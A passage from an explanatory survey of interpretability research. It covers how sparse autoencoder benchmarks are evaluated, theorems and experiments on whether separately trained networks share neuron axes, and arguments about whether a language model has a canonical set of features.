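One of the six, sparse probing, measures how well a few latents predict a property of a text, such as its language. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It deletes the latents most linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents that matter most for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks that this affects classifiers for other categories less than the classifier for that one.

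Chanin first tested whether the scores reflect the accuracy of an SAE's dictionary, using artificial activation vectors built from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 SAEs of five designs on these vectors and added an "oracle" that used the true directions and activations of the 4,096 most frequent features. On SCR at its standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the oracle. When the test deleted 500 latents, SAEs with more accurate dictionaries tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64. TPP scores at the standard setting were almost uncorrelated with dictionary accuracy.

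Sparse probing did much better, with correlations of up to 0.87. But when the test used 16 latents to detect a single feature, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, even though the SAEs' average similarity to the true atoms ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A nearly perfect score on this test therefore doesn't mean an SAE has found the right dictionary.

Chanin tracked the scores during training on the language model Gemma 2 2B. With 500 latents deleted, SCR and TPP both fell, as if training made the SAEs worse. He also trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds each, to see whether the tests could distinguish similar designs. Only seven of 34 metrics clearly distinguished them, and four of those just measured reconstruction. On several of the other metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed.

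An SAE's score can change even when the same test is repeated. For one large SAE, two TPP scores, each from a single run, had to differ by at least 0.083 to count as reliably different when the test deleted 50 latents, and by at least 0.039 when it deleted 500. Nelson and colleagues reported TPP scores of 0.044 for their full design and 0.043 for an ordinary TopK SAE. That difference is far too small to favour either one.

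These tests can detect large differences between SAEs, and a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable. But we can't yet use them to determine which of two similar dictionaries is closer to the truth. Chanin's checks against known features all used artificial data, so even the tests that passed may fail on a real model in ways that nobody can measure.

### Disagreement as evidence

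Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a universal list of the features a model uses. This is well supported for current SAEs, whose dictionaries depend on the seed, the design and the number of latents. Leask and colleagues found no size at which a dictionary became both complete and atomic.

To conclude that no canonical set exists, we would also have to assume that SAEs would find one if it existed. Researchers can test this assumption on artificial data, where they know the true dictionary, and it often fails. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The SAEs recovered the features well, with an average similarity of 0.95 to the true dictionary, but the similarity between SAEs from different runs was only 0.77. With twice as many latents as features, different runs could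 represent the same feature with different latents.

SAEs can also fail to recover the true dictionary. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Alexis D., 2026), the artificial data included features that occur only together with others, as "poodle" occurs only with "dog". None of the first 200 SAEs recovered the full dictionary, although their reconstructions were almost perfect. Their atoms typically had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 to the true ones, and their codes had about ten times as many active latents as they should have. Another 3,300 runs with a more standard training method showed the same behaviour.

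If SAEs usually disagree even when a canonical dictionary exists, their disagreement is only weak evidence against one. Suppose they would disagree 95% of the time if a canonical dictionary existed and 100% of the time if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, observing disagreement would multiply the odds against a canonical dictionary by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Finding latents that aren't atomic is also weak evidence, because a sparsity penalty can favour combined latents even when the data come from simpler features.

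Nelson and colleagues' results are somewhat stronger evidence. Their full design recovered an artificial dictionary of 4,096 atoms almost perfectly, but the dictionaries it learned from Pythia-160M with the same number of latents agreed poorly with each other. This makes it less likely that Pythia's activations come from a dictionary as simple as the artificial one, though they could still come from one that is larger or harder to learn.

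The agreement between SAEs also seems to depend on what the model learned, not just on the SAE's design. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed. Automatic descriptions wouldn't have revealed this difference, because latents from the random model could also receive high interpretability scores.

The unstable latents rarely recurred individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. This region had fewer effective dimensions than the one covered by stable latents. One possible explanation is that the model's features in this region have no preferred directions, so only the region as a whole is a property of the model.

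But the same pattern can arise when preferred directions do exist. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 definite feature directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the directions in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly on every run, but the latents they learned for the 20 in the plane had only about a 25% chance of recurring in another run. Gerasimov and colleagues recovered some of those 20 directions by grouping the inputs on which only one unstable latent was active.

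## Do separately trained networks settle on the same axes?

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network often learn different dictionaries. Neurons might be more consistent, because the nonlinearity fixes their axes, but two networks can each have a privileged basis without having the same one. If we train a network twice from different random weights, the neurons in the two copies might respond to quite different things.

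Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that, under certain conditions, the neurons in separately trained networks must match. They start from Cao and Yamins's earlier idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions to a harder task will be more alike.

### Weak and strong alignment

The theorems compare pre-activations, which are the numbers that enter the nonlinearity. Let z^A(x) and z^B(x) be the pre-activations that networks A and B compute at some layer for the input x. The networks are weakly aligned at that layer if a single affine map (a matrix T followed by a constant shift a) converts one into the other:

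$$z^B(x) = T\,z^A(x) + a \quad \text{for every input } x$$

T must not send two different vectors to the same place, but it can rotate and stretch the space, so weak alignment ignores the axes. Strong alignment requires each coordinate of A to be a multiple of its own coordinate of B:

$$z^B_{\pi(j)}(x) = \alpha_j\, z^A_j(x), \qquad \alpha_j \neq 0$$

where π pairs up the coordinates.

Weak alignment at one layer does not determine whether two networks share the same axes. Suppose network A has pre-activations (z₁, z₂), and network B represents the same vector on axes rotated by 45 degrees, as (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. The two are weakly aligned, but no coordinate of one is a multiple of a coordinate of the other.

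The difference appears one layer later. When z₂ is fixed at 1 and z₁ rises from −2 to 2, ReLU(z₁) in A is flat until z₁ reaches 0 and then climbs, so any weighted sum that includes it bends at 0. B's two pre-activations cross zero at z₁ = −1 and z₁ = 1, so its weighted sums bend at those points instead. An affine map can change how sharply a graph bends but not where. If the next layer in each network gives these neurons non-zero weights, the two networks are therefore not weakly aligned at that layer.

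The proof for ReLU layers of any size uses the same idea. Where a neuron's pre-activation crosses zero, the slope of the next layer's input jumps by an amount proportional to the neuron's outgoing weights. T never sends a non-zero vector to zero, so it can't erase the jump. So if the networks are weakly aligned at both layers, they must bend in the same places. Each bend lies on the flat surface where one pre-activation is zero, and two affine functions that are zero on the same surface are multiples of each other, so each neuron in A has a partner in B. The multiple can be negative, because the bend is in the same place whichever side of it the neuron is active on.

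The argument applies only to neurons that put a bend in the network's function. Yamins and Nayebi call a ReLU axis "used" if the inputs fall on both sides of its zero point and the next layer gives it non-zero weight. A neuron that is positive for every input acts as a linear function, so it doesn't count. Two neurons that bend in the same place, such as ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), count as one axis.

### How much of a layer has to match?

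Let m(ε) be the smallest number of used axes with which any network of the given architecture can bring the loss down to ε, and let d be the number of neurons in A's layer. If A reaches that loss, and A and B are exactly weakly aligned at this layer and the next, then

$$\text{fraction of A's axes matched in B} \;\ge\; \frac{m(\varepsilon)}{d}$$

The ten neurons that approximated x² in an earlier example show how the bound works. For x between 0 and 10, their weighted sum is a chain of straight segments that bends at 1, 2, …, 9. If the task is to reproduce this chain exactly, every solution needs nine used axes, because each neuron can bend the output at only one point. The tenth neuron, ReLU(x), doesn't count as used because x is never negative. The bound is therefore 9/10, and a second network must meet it because its neurons must bend the output at the same nine points.

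Widening the layer or allowing more error weakens the guarantee. With 100 neurons and the same task, it covers only 9 of them. If the target is x² itself and errors of up to 1 are acceptable, four straight segments are enough. They need only three bends, which lowers the bound for ten neurons to 3/10.

Extra neurons let a network represent the same function in many ways. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) prove that a broad class of function-preserving changes to a one-hidden-layer network can only add, duplicate or rescale its neurons' responses. For example, we can add a neuron with zero outgoing weight, or replace a neuron with two copies that share its outgoing weight. Two wide networks can compute exactly the same function even when the similarities between inputs, measured from their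 neurons' responses, are almost completely different. Theiss and colleagues also show that, under some conditions, choosing the network with the smallest weights removes this freedom. Yamins and Nayebi count duplicates once, so their theorem concerns the list of distinct axes, not the number of copies of each.

Yamins and Nayebi expect the ratio of m to d to be "often not tiny" and perhaps high, even though modern networks have far more parameters than they seem to need. They argue that m should be compared with the width of one layer, not the total number of parameters. They expect a substantial ratio because layer widths are modest for tasks as broad as predicting text, and because larger language models keep reaching lower losses. They present this as a reasonable prior, which pruning experiments or retraining with narrower layers could test.

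This evidence is indirect because m measures only the width the task requires, and a trained network might use every neuron in a layer even when a much narrower layer would suffice. Such a network could still exceed the bound, because exact weak alignment at both layers forces every used axis to match.

Real networks are never exactly aligned. A second theorem allows for this by subtracting a penalty that grows with the square of the alignment errors. The penalty includes a constant that depends on the networks being compared, and Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated it for any standard architecture. We therefore can't yet use the formula to get a guaranteed fraction for two real networks.

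### From the last layer backwards

Yamins and Nayebi prove that alignment between two networks can spread backwards from the last layer, an effect they call zippering. Each pre-activation is a weighted sum of nonlinear functions computed by the neurons in the previous layer. If the networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no neuron's contribution can be reproduced by the others, two such sums can almost never agree unless they are built from the same functions. Weak alignment at the last layer therefore forces strong alignment one layer earlier. Strong alignment includes weak alignment, so the same argument applies to the layer before that.

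"Almost never" means that the exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of all possible weights. But training doesn't choose weights uniformly from that space, so it could still favour the exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it would, but they leave the question open.

In the approximate version, a mismatch can grow by a factor L with each step back. If e is the mismatch at the last layer, the fraction of axes that match with accuracy θ is at least

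$$1 - \frac{e^2 \prod L^2}{(1-\theta)^2\, d}$$

For example, with a width of 1,000, an accuracy of 0.9, a mismatch of 0.1 and L = 2 at every step, at least 94% of the axes match three layers back. Five layers back, the bound is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Large language models have dozens of layers, so the approximate theorem is useful for them only if errors grow slowly or the outputs agree very closely.

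Two networks that solve the same task also needn't compute the same function. In the XOR task, the output should be 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Two ReLU neurons can do this in at least two ways:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

Both formulas compute XOR correctly on all four inputs, but they differ elsewhere. At (0.5, 0.5), the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. Their neurons also change slope along different lines. Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights and obtained six distinct solutions, which fall into two families that compute different functions.

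The XOR example doesn't contradict the theorems, which require agreement over a continuous range of inputs. XOR is also an easy task, so we would expect several solutions under the contravariance idea. But the example shows that good performance on the training data is a weaker condition than the proofs assume.

Experiments on real networks partly support the theory. Yamins and Nayebi cite Thobani and colleagues (2025), who compared AlexNet-like image classifiers trained from different seeds. The networks were close to weakly aligned just before each nonlinearity, much less so just after it, and close again before the next one. Yamins and Nayebi take this repeated return to alignment as evidence that the networks keep the information needed for the task in shared axes. But if every neuron had matched one in the other network up to a positive multiple, ReLU would have preserved the match.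 The drop in alignment after the nonlinearity therefore suggests that many neurons had no exact counterpart.

### Shared axes in vision networks and brains

Researchers have compared the units of separately trained networks since at least 2015, when Li and colleagues matched neurons across image classifiers. They found that some individual neurons had similar counterparts in other networks, but also that some groups of neurons spanned the same subspace along different axes in each network.

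*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) extended the comparison to brains. The researchers pair each unit in one system with the most strongly correlated unit in the other, then measure each pair's correlation on new stimuli. They repeat this after randomly rotating one system's axes. Rotation preserves the distances between activation vectors, so if the correlations fall, the original axes must have been special. They found consistent axes between individuals, between image and sound networks with different architectures and training goals, and between such networks and the corresponding brain systems.

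One possible reason separately trained networks settle on the same axes is that some axes work better than others. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 small image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. The networks that matched were more accurate at every layer tested, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. However, the measure of alignment was also sensitive to the overall geometry of the activations, so networks trained to avoid the reference may have lost useful information as well as useful axes.

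Elementwise nonlinearities can't be the only cause of special axes in these networks. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) predicted one person's brain responses to photographs from small subsets of a network's units. In some vision transformers, a few units predicted the responses much better than a few randomly rotated axes did, even though the layers had no nonlinearity at their output. With the same architecture, the effect was stronger in networks trained to match images with text, or trained without labels, than in networks trained on labelled images. Robinson and Bonner mention optimisers such as Adam as a possible cause.

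The link between performance and convergence is also uncertain. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) broke down the similarity patterns of 162 vision models into a small number of dimensions and counted how often each one recurred. The recurring dimensions were more interpretable than the others, but the models' performance, size, training data and objectives didn't explain which ones recurred. If harder constraints produce more agreement, we might expect some of these factors to matter. But the dimensions came from similarities between objects, not from individual neurons, so the result doesn't test the theorems directly.

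### Shared axes in language models

The evidence for matching neurons in language models is weaker. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) cites a test of five separately trained GPT-2 models in which only 1–5% of neurons passed the threshold for being universal. If weak alignment had held exactly at every layer, and the task had required most of the neurons, the theory would imply far more matches. Either at least one of these conditions fails in GPT-2, or many neurons match too loosely to pass the threshold. GPT-2 also uses GELU, whereas the main theorems cover ReLU and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, though Yamins and Nayebi expect the ideas to extend to GELU.

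Most of the matches that do exist are not due to chance. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) pairs neurons from two Pythia models with different seeds if each is the other's closest match. Shuffling the inputs to one model, so that the comparison paired responses to different text, left only about 20 to 100 matches.

Neurons with a clear meaning seem to recur across networks more often than others. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) measured how selectively each neuron responded and how strongly it correlated with its closest match in another system. More selective neurons had closer matches in all 12 comparisons between four vision models. The pattern was weaker among three language models, and it also appeared in recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques (58 and 110 neurons). A small set of selective neurons may therefore recur across models, while the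 rest depend on the random seed.

Yamins and Nayebi prove that separately trained transformers have matching axes inside their MLPs, and they prove a corresponding result for attention heads. In the residual stream, they prove only weak alignment, because nothing there acts on the coordinates separately. They suggest that some studies failed to find shared axes in vision transformers because they looked in the residual stream.

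De Varda and colleagues found that language models matched slightly better on their original axes than after a random rotation, and the effect was consistent across models. They used the same matching method to compare Pythia-160M with other models on 627 sentences. The average correlation between paired coordinates was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after rotation. A second Pythia-160M with a different seed matched better overall, at 0.30, but rotation reduced the score by about the same amount. For two sets of human brain scans, rotation lowered the correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 and from 0.071 to 0.052.

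Most of this small advantage develops during training. In five sizes of Pythia, the average gap between the original and rotated axes was 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest, but haven't yet tested, that residual coordinates might get this advantage from MLP neurons. Adam adjusts each MLP output weight separately, so a coordinate could come to receive most of its input from a few neurons. If those neurons recur across models, the coordinate would too.

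### Fixing the order of the neurons

Strong alignment leaves the order of the neurons open, so the 17th neuron in one network may match the 230th in another. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, ask when each feature will land on the same neuron in every training run. They call this neuron identifiability. An ordinary MLP doesn't have it, because swapping two neurons along with their weights changes nothing. Designers can remove this symmetry by building fixed differences between neurons into the architecture:

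$$W_{\text{eff}} = F + D \odot W$$

Here W holds the trainable weights, F and D are fixed matrices that are the same in every run, and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. A zero in D prevents training from changing the corresponding weight.

Whether these differences have any effect depends on the data. Suppose every input has the form (x, 0.1x), and one of two neurons needs to compute ReLU(x). Neuron 1 can use both inputs, while the design fixes neuron 2's weight on the first input at zero. Neuron 2 can still compute ReLU(x) with a weight of 10 on the second input, but neuron 1 can do it with a weight vector of length about 1. The design alone doesn't determine which neuron will compute the function, but training usually favours small weights, so neuron 1 is more likely to do so.

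Bürgin and colleagues conclude that a symmetry can be broken to varying degrees. If the differences are too easy to work around, separate training runs can still assign features to different neurons. If the assignment is consistent, researchers can merge the hidden layers of two networks without first matching their neurons. A fixed order obtained this way partly reflects the designer's choice of F and D, so the task alone does not determine it.

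### Matching neurons without finding features

Two networks can learn the same features but represent them on different axes. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), small models trained from different seeds learned many of the same features but spread them over their neurons differently. Almost no neuron had a correlation of 0.5 or higher with any neuron in the other model. Comparing SAE latents instead of neurons greatly increased agreement for models with 16 or 32 neurons. It reduced agreement for models with 8 neurons, possibly because the two seeds had few features in common.

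Matching axes can also lack a clear meaning. If one neuron in each of two networks responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, the pair can satisfy strong alignment perfectly. The theorem establishes that the two neurons compute the same function up to scale, but that function need not correspond to a single concept.

The matched neurons of a layer also can't form an overcomplete dictionary for that layer, because a layer has only one neuron per dimension. In the residual stream, however, each MLP neuron adds a multiple of one direction, and an MLP usually has more neurons than the stream has dimensions. Matching neurons across models could therefore produce a long list of shared directions. But the theorems don't show that a few of these directions are enough to describe each vector in the stream, or that later layers read information along them.

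## Is there a fact about which features a model uses?

Even if every training run produced the same dictionary for a layer, the rest of the network might not use the features in it. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that researchers run this risk whenever they decompose one layer's activations in isolation, whether with SAEs, principal component analysis or single neurons. They distinguish features of the activations from features of the model.

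### Activations and computation

Features of the activations summarise the statistics of the activation vectors. One way to define them precisely is as the features that let us write down the vectors in the fewest bits. SAEs are trained for roughly this goal, because a sparse code takes few bits to write down.

Features of the model are the variables that its own computation is organised around. To define them, Chughtai and Bushnaq draw the whole network as a causal graph. Each feature is a node, and an arrow between two nodes means that the first helps to compute the second. Different ways of decomposing the activations produce different graphs. The features of the model are the nodes of the simplest graph, which has few arrows and keeps circuits with different jobs apart. (A circuit is a group of weights that together carry out one task.)

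Chughtai and Bushnaq write that a model "surely has some ground truth set of features it uses". This is a realist view, because it treats which features a model uses as a fact about the network that doesn't depend on the researcher's data or method.

Their first case is a network that takes two numbers, x and y, and processes them separately. Every input in the data lies on a complicated curve, but the network doesn't use this fact. Suppose for simplicity that the curve is y = x². An SAE with many latents could give each short stretch of the curve its own latent. The latent for the stretch around (2, 4) would be specific, easy to describe and good for reconstruction. But given the input (2, 1), which is off the curve, the network still processes the 2 and the 1 separately. A graph with the nodes x and y predicts this, while a graph with a node for every stretch has far more arrows and predicts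 nothing about points off the curve.

Real data contain many more regularities than a finite network can learn to use. Activation vectors are functions of the inputs, so they still contain many of the regularities the network doesn't use. Explaining a model's activations completely could therefore be harder than explaining the model.

A network may also use a regularity but divide it differently from an SAE. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a curve in ten dimensions that later layers read along 100 directions, clustered on the few stretches that matter most. An SAE with 500 latents would divide the same curve into 500 short segments, most of which would not match any of the 100 directions. Chughtai and Bushnaq report that GPT-2 has a real curve of this kind, representing a token's position in the text. SAEs trained on the input to the first layer break this curve into many latents.

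The coloured shapes of the earlier sections raise the same problem. An SAE learns whichever dictionary is sparser, but later layers could read colours and shapes separately or in combination. Separate latents are sometimes sparser. If an input contained three colours and three shapes in every pairing, six separate latents would be active, compared with nine combined ones. Whichever dictionary is sparser, the model might use the other because it suits the later computation.

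The network that approximates x² had one important direction, which we could find in the next layer's weights but not in the activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq also describe a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each with ten neurons, so the average neuron helps compute 20 functions. Each function occupies ten dimensions, and perhaps only one direction among them matters to later layers. Latents along the other directions could still look meaningful, because they would be active on inputs related to the same function.

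### Objections

Readers of the post suggested testing a candidate feature by changing it and checking whether the output changes as expected. This can expose a latent that has no effect. But in the curve example, adding the direction (2, 4) changes both x and y, so the output changes even though the network doesn't use the curve. An effect on the output shows that a direction overlaps with something the network reads, but, as noted in the reply to the objection, it doesn't distinguish a true feature from a direction that is merely close to one.

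Another reader thought it didn't matter whether a model uses "red square" or "red" and "square", because the model doesn't use human concepts at all and researchers have to translate what it does into them. If the latents for red squares and red circles cover everything red, we can add up their effects on a later feature to get the effect of red. On this view, latents for combinations don't misrepresent anything.

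The reply was that the same defence would work for neurons, since they describe a layer's activations without error and every feature direction is some combination of them. Researchers want a decomposition because it is hard to work out the right combinations from the later computation. The critic agreed that this was fair but still thought that latents with a human meaning were worth much more than neurons, even if they divided concepts differently from the model.

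Several readers found the title too strong. A layer's activations contain all the information that later layers need, so they are a natural place to start. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that they had no conclusive argument and said this was why the title includes "may be doomed". Their examples show that activations alone can be insufficient, but not how often this happens in real models.

### Readable latents in random networks

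If SAEs can find features of the data that a model doesn't use, they should also find some in a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained SAEs on the residual streams of both the original and the randomised models. One randomised version kept the trained token embeddings, and another randomised those too. They also used Pythia's weights from before training.

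In the control, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding. The same token then had a different vector each time it appeared, so the model's activations carried no consistent information about the text.

To score a latent, a language model was given texts that activated the latent and wrote a description of it. The model was then given texts with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marks matched the latent's activity. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The scores for trained and randomised models differed more in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result of Bricken and colleagues, whose scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

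A simple argument shows how random weights can preserve sparse structure. Suppose a layer's input is a sparse sum of dictionary atoms, h = Dz. A random matrix W turns it into

$$W h = (W D)\, z$$

which is a sparse sum with the same code z and a new dictionary, WD. If the words in a text already form a sparse code, the output of the random layer has one too. Nonlinearities may even help. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a random two-layer MLP, SAEs could describe the outputs more sparsely than the inputs, and the same was true of random noise. They leave open which effect explains the results for transformers.

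In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas in the random models they mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. A description such as "the word *river*" can score highly in either case, because the score doesn't measure how much computation went into the latent.

Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs miss what trained models learn. A random network still passes on information about its input, and an SAE might describe that information accurately. According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to how the descriptions were generated and scored. Still, a latent can be readable without the model using it. Gerasimov and colleagues' stability test did separate trained from random weights in GPT-2, but it also examines only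 activations, so it can't show what later layers read.

### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Even if we knew which features every circuit in a model reads, we could not always collect them into one dictionary for each layer. Bushnaq has constructed an example in which this cannot be done.

Answering this question requires separating three assumptions about features. The first is that a feature's value is a single number. The second is that a circuit can read this number from the activation vector with a dot product. The third is that the activation vector is the sum of all the feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. The third assumption doesn't follow from the second, though people often think it does. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) similarly distinguishes linear accessibility (features can be read linearly) from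 linear representation (the activations embed features linearly).

In the example, a language model represents 1,000 animals in a space of only 50 dimensions. Fifty perpendicular directions represent attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal's direction is a particular mixture of them. Some circuits read the animal directions, for instance to recall facts about elephants, while others read the attribute directions. A circuit about allergies reads furriness, and a circuit about economic growth might read the same "size" direction that the model uses for animals.

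Call the animal directions fᵢ and the attribute directions gⱼ, with values cᵢ and bⱼ. Either list describes the activation vector completely:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad h = \sum_{j=1}^{50} b_j g_j$$

Both sets of features satisfy the first two assumptions, since each feature's value is a number that some circuit reads with a dot product. But we can't put all 1,050 features into one sum, because each set's sum already equals h, so the combined sum would be 2h.

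An example with two attributes shows what happens if we halve all the weights to compensate. Suppose the direction for "bear" is 0.6 times size plus 0.8 times furriness. When a bear is present, the halved dictionary gives "bear" a weight of 0.5, size 0.3 and furriness 0.4, which add up to the right vector. But a circuit that reads size should get 0.6, and only 0.3 comes from the size latent. The other 0.3 comes from the bear latent. A circuit that reads "bear" should get 1, and it gets 0.5 from the bear latent, 0.18 from size and 0.32 from furriness. Neither circuit has a simple connection to the feature it uses, because each depends on more than one latent.

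To count the connections in the full example, we assume that each of the 1,050 features has one circuit that reads it, and we ignore small overlaps between animals.

| Nodes in the graph | Arrows to animal circuits | Arrows to attribute circuits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1,000 | 50,000 | 51,000 |
| Attributes | 50,000 | 50 | 50,050 |
| Both, at half weight | 51,000 | 50,050 | 101,050 |
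| The direction each circuit reads | 1,000 | 50 | 1,050 |

The first three rows are dictionaries for the activation vector, and each makes some circuits look very complicated. The last row isn't a dictionary, because its values don't add up to the vector.

A dictionary that includes both kinds of direction can still give short codes. An unusually cute rabbit might be coded as "rabbit" plus 0.2 times "cute", which is shorter than a list of 50 attributes or a mixture of many animals. But a circuit that reads cuteness receives 0.2 plus the cuteness of an ordinary rabbit, so the code doesn't contain the number the circuit uses.

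### Signal or interference?

An animal's direction has length one, so the squares of its 50 attribute coordinates add up to 1, and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√50, or 0.14. Two unrelated directions in 50 dimensions also have a typical dot product of about 0.14, positive or negative. When a parrot is present, a circuit that reads the elephant direction therefore gets a signal of roughly that size instead of zero, which a threshold can remove.

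The same applies if the model adds the direction for "tiny" to the one for "elephant". The elephant circuit then reads 1 plus or minus about 0.14. If seven other features were present at full strength and their interference all had the same sign, the total would be about as large as the elephant signal. So only a few features can be strongly present at once.

In ordinary superposition, an overlap of 0.14 is an error that later layers have to work despite. In Bushnaq's example, the overlap between "elephant" and "size" is information about how big elephants are, and some circuits depend on it. To tell whether an overlap is noise or information, we have to look at the circuits as well as the activation vectors.

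### Are only the attributes basic?

Some readers objected that this model has no real feature for elephants. It represents an elephant only as a bundle of attributes, so it can't represent an elephant with arbitrary attributes, or distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. A real elephant feature would have its own direction, separate from all the attributes, that indicated an elephant whatever it looked like. Without that direction, the 50 attributes are the basic units and a dictionary of attributes is correct.

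Bushnaq replied that we can call the attributes basic, but the circuits for animal facts would still be unintelligible when described in terms of attributes, because each would have 50 connections. By the same reasoning we could call neurons basic, since every feature in a layer is a combination of them. The model can also represent a tiny elephant in two ways, either by adding "tiny" to "elephant" or by giving tiny elephants their own animal direction, as if they were another species.

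Another reader asked what would happen if further training added a new attribute, such as whether an animal's name scores well in Scrabble. New circuits might read a bundle of attributes that included it while old circuits kept reading the old bundle, so the two would not share a single elephant feature. Bushnaq answered that any model's direction for elephants can shift during further training, so that old and new circuits read slightly different directions, and that a good method should show both.

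The example can also give each animal a separate label. Bushnaq suggests a space of 100 dimensions, with 50 for attributes and 50 in which each animal has its own random direction, and expects the same problem. The problem arises only if the circuits read an animal's whole direction. If they read only the label, a dictionary of labels and attributes would describe both kinds of circuit well. So the disagreement depends on what circuits in real models read, which can't be determined from a hypothetical model.

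Bushnaq suspects that often no decomposition of a language model's activations gives a simple graph, because the model contains many circuits and there is little reason for them to share a set of directions. He calls this a guess. If he is right, a model could use definite features and still have no canonical dictionary. Chughtai and Bushnaq's definition would also need to change, because it relies on the best decomposition of the activations, and even that one would not give a simple graph.

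### Features that need more than one number

The first of the three assumptions, that a feature's value is a single number, can fail too. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. A model can then answer a question such as which day comes two days after Monday by moving a fixed angle around the circle. Moving the represented day to a different point on the circle changed the model's answers, so the model uses the circle in computing them.

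One direction isn't enough to represent a circle. If the days of the week lie on a circle with Monday at angle zero, Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal coordinate, and only the vertical coordinate distinguishes them. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if we can't split it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates always occur together and each limits the other's possible values.

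We can rotate the two axes within the plane of the circle and still describe the days equally well, so the plane is a property of the model but the choice of axes is arbitrary. A canonical list of features would have to include planes and larger subspaces as well as directions. An SAE can only cover a circle with a set of separate directions, and different runs could place them at different angles.

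### Adding information about later layers

If activations alone are not enough, we can also give the method gradients. The gradient of a later quantity with respect to a layer's activations shows which changes in the layer would affect that quantity. In the two-neuron network that computes |x|, the gradient of the output is (1, 1) for every input, which is the direction that the next layer reads.

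Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) built a method on this idea in *The Local Interaction Basis*. The method starts at the last layer and works backwards. In each layer, it first drops directions along which the activations hardly vary and rescales the rest to vary equally. It then collects the gradients of the next layer's features for every input and finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of them. It removes directions that have no influence on the next layer and scales the others according to their influence. Finally, it builds a graph of how strongly the features in neighbouring layers interact.

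On a transformer trained to do modular addition and a small image classifier, this basis isolated more of the features that mattered for the computation than principal component analysis did, and its features interacted more sparsely. It gave little benefit on GPT-2 and a language model with a million parameters, where the features were no easier to interpret and most interactions remained dense. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so it cannot represent superposition or all the animals and attributes. The proof that its directions give the sparsest interactions covers only a single input, so for a whole dataset they are a reasonable guess.

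A transcoder has a large dictionary, like an SAE, but is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input through a sparse code, so it imitates the MLP's computation as well as describing the activations. A per-layer transcoder does this for one MLP, while the latents of a cross-layer transcoder can write to several later layers.

Readers of Chughtai and Bushnaq's post noticed that this doesn't fix the first example. If a layer only rotates the plane that contains the ignored curve, a transcoder can still assign a latent to each stretch of the curve and predict where that stretch ends up. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that ordinary transcoders have several of the same problems as SAEs.

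A transcoder can also reproduce a model's output through a different computation from the model's own. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, replaced all four MLPs of a small language model with transcoders and trained them together to preserve the model's predictions. The best of these increased the prediction loss by only 0.32. But when each transcoder received the original model's activations instead of those altered by earlier transcoders, the increase was between 1.6 and 2.2. The transcoders had learned to correct one another's errors, which the original MLPs don't do.

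### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition starts with the weights instead of the activations. It divides each weight matrix into simple parts called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent reads the activation vector along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition.

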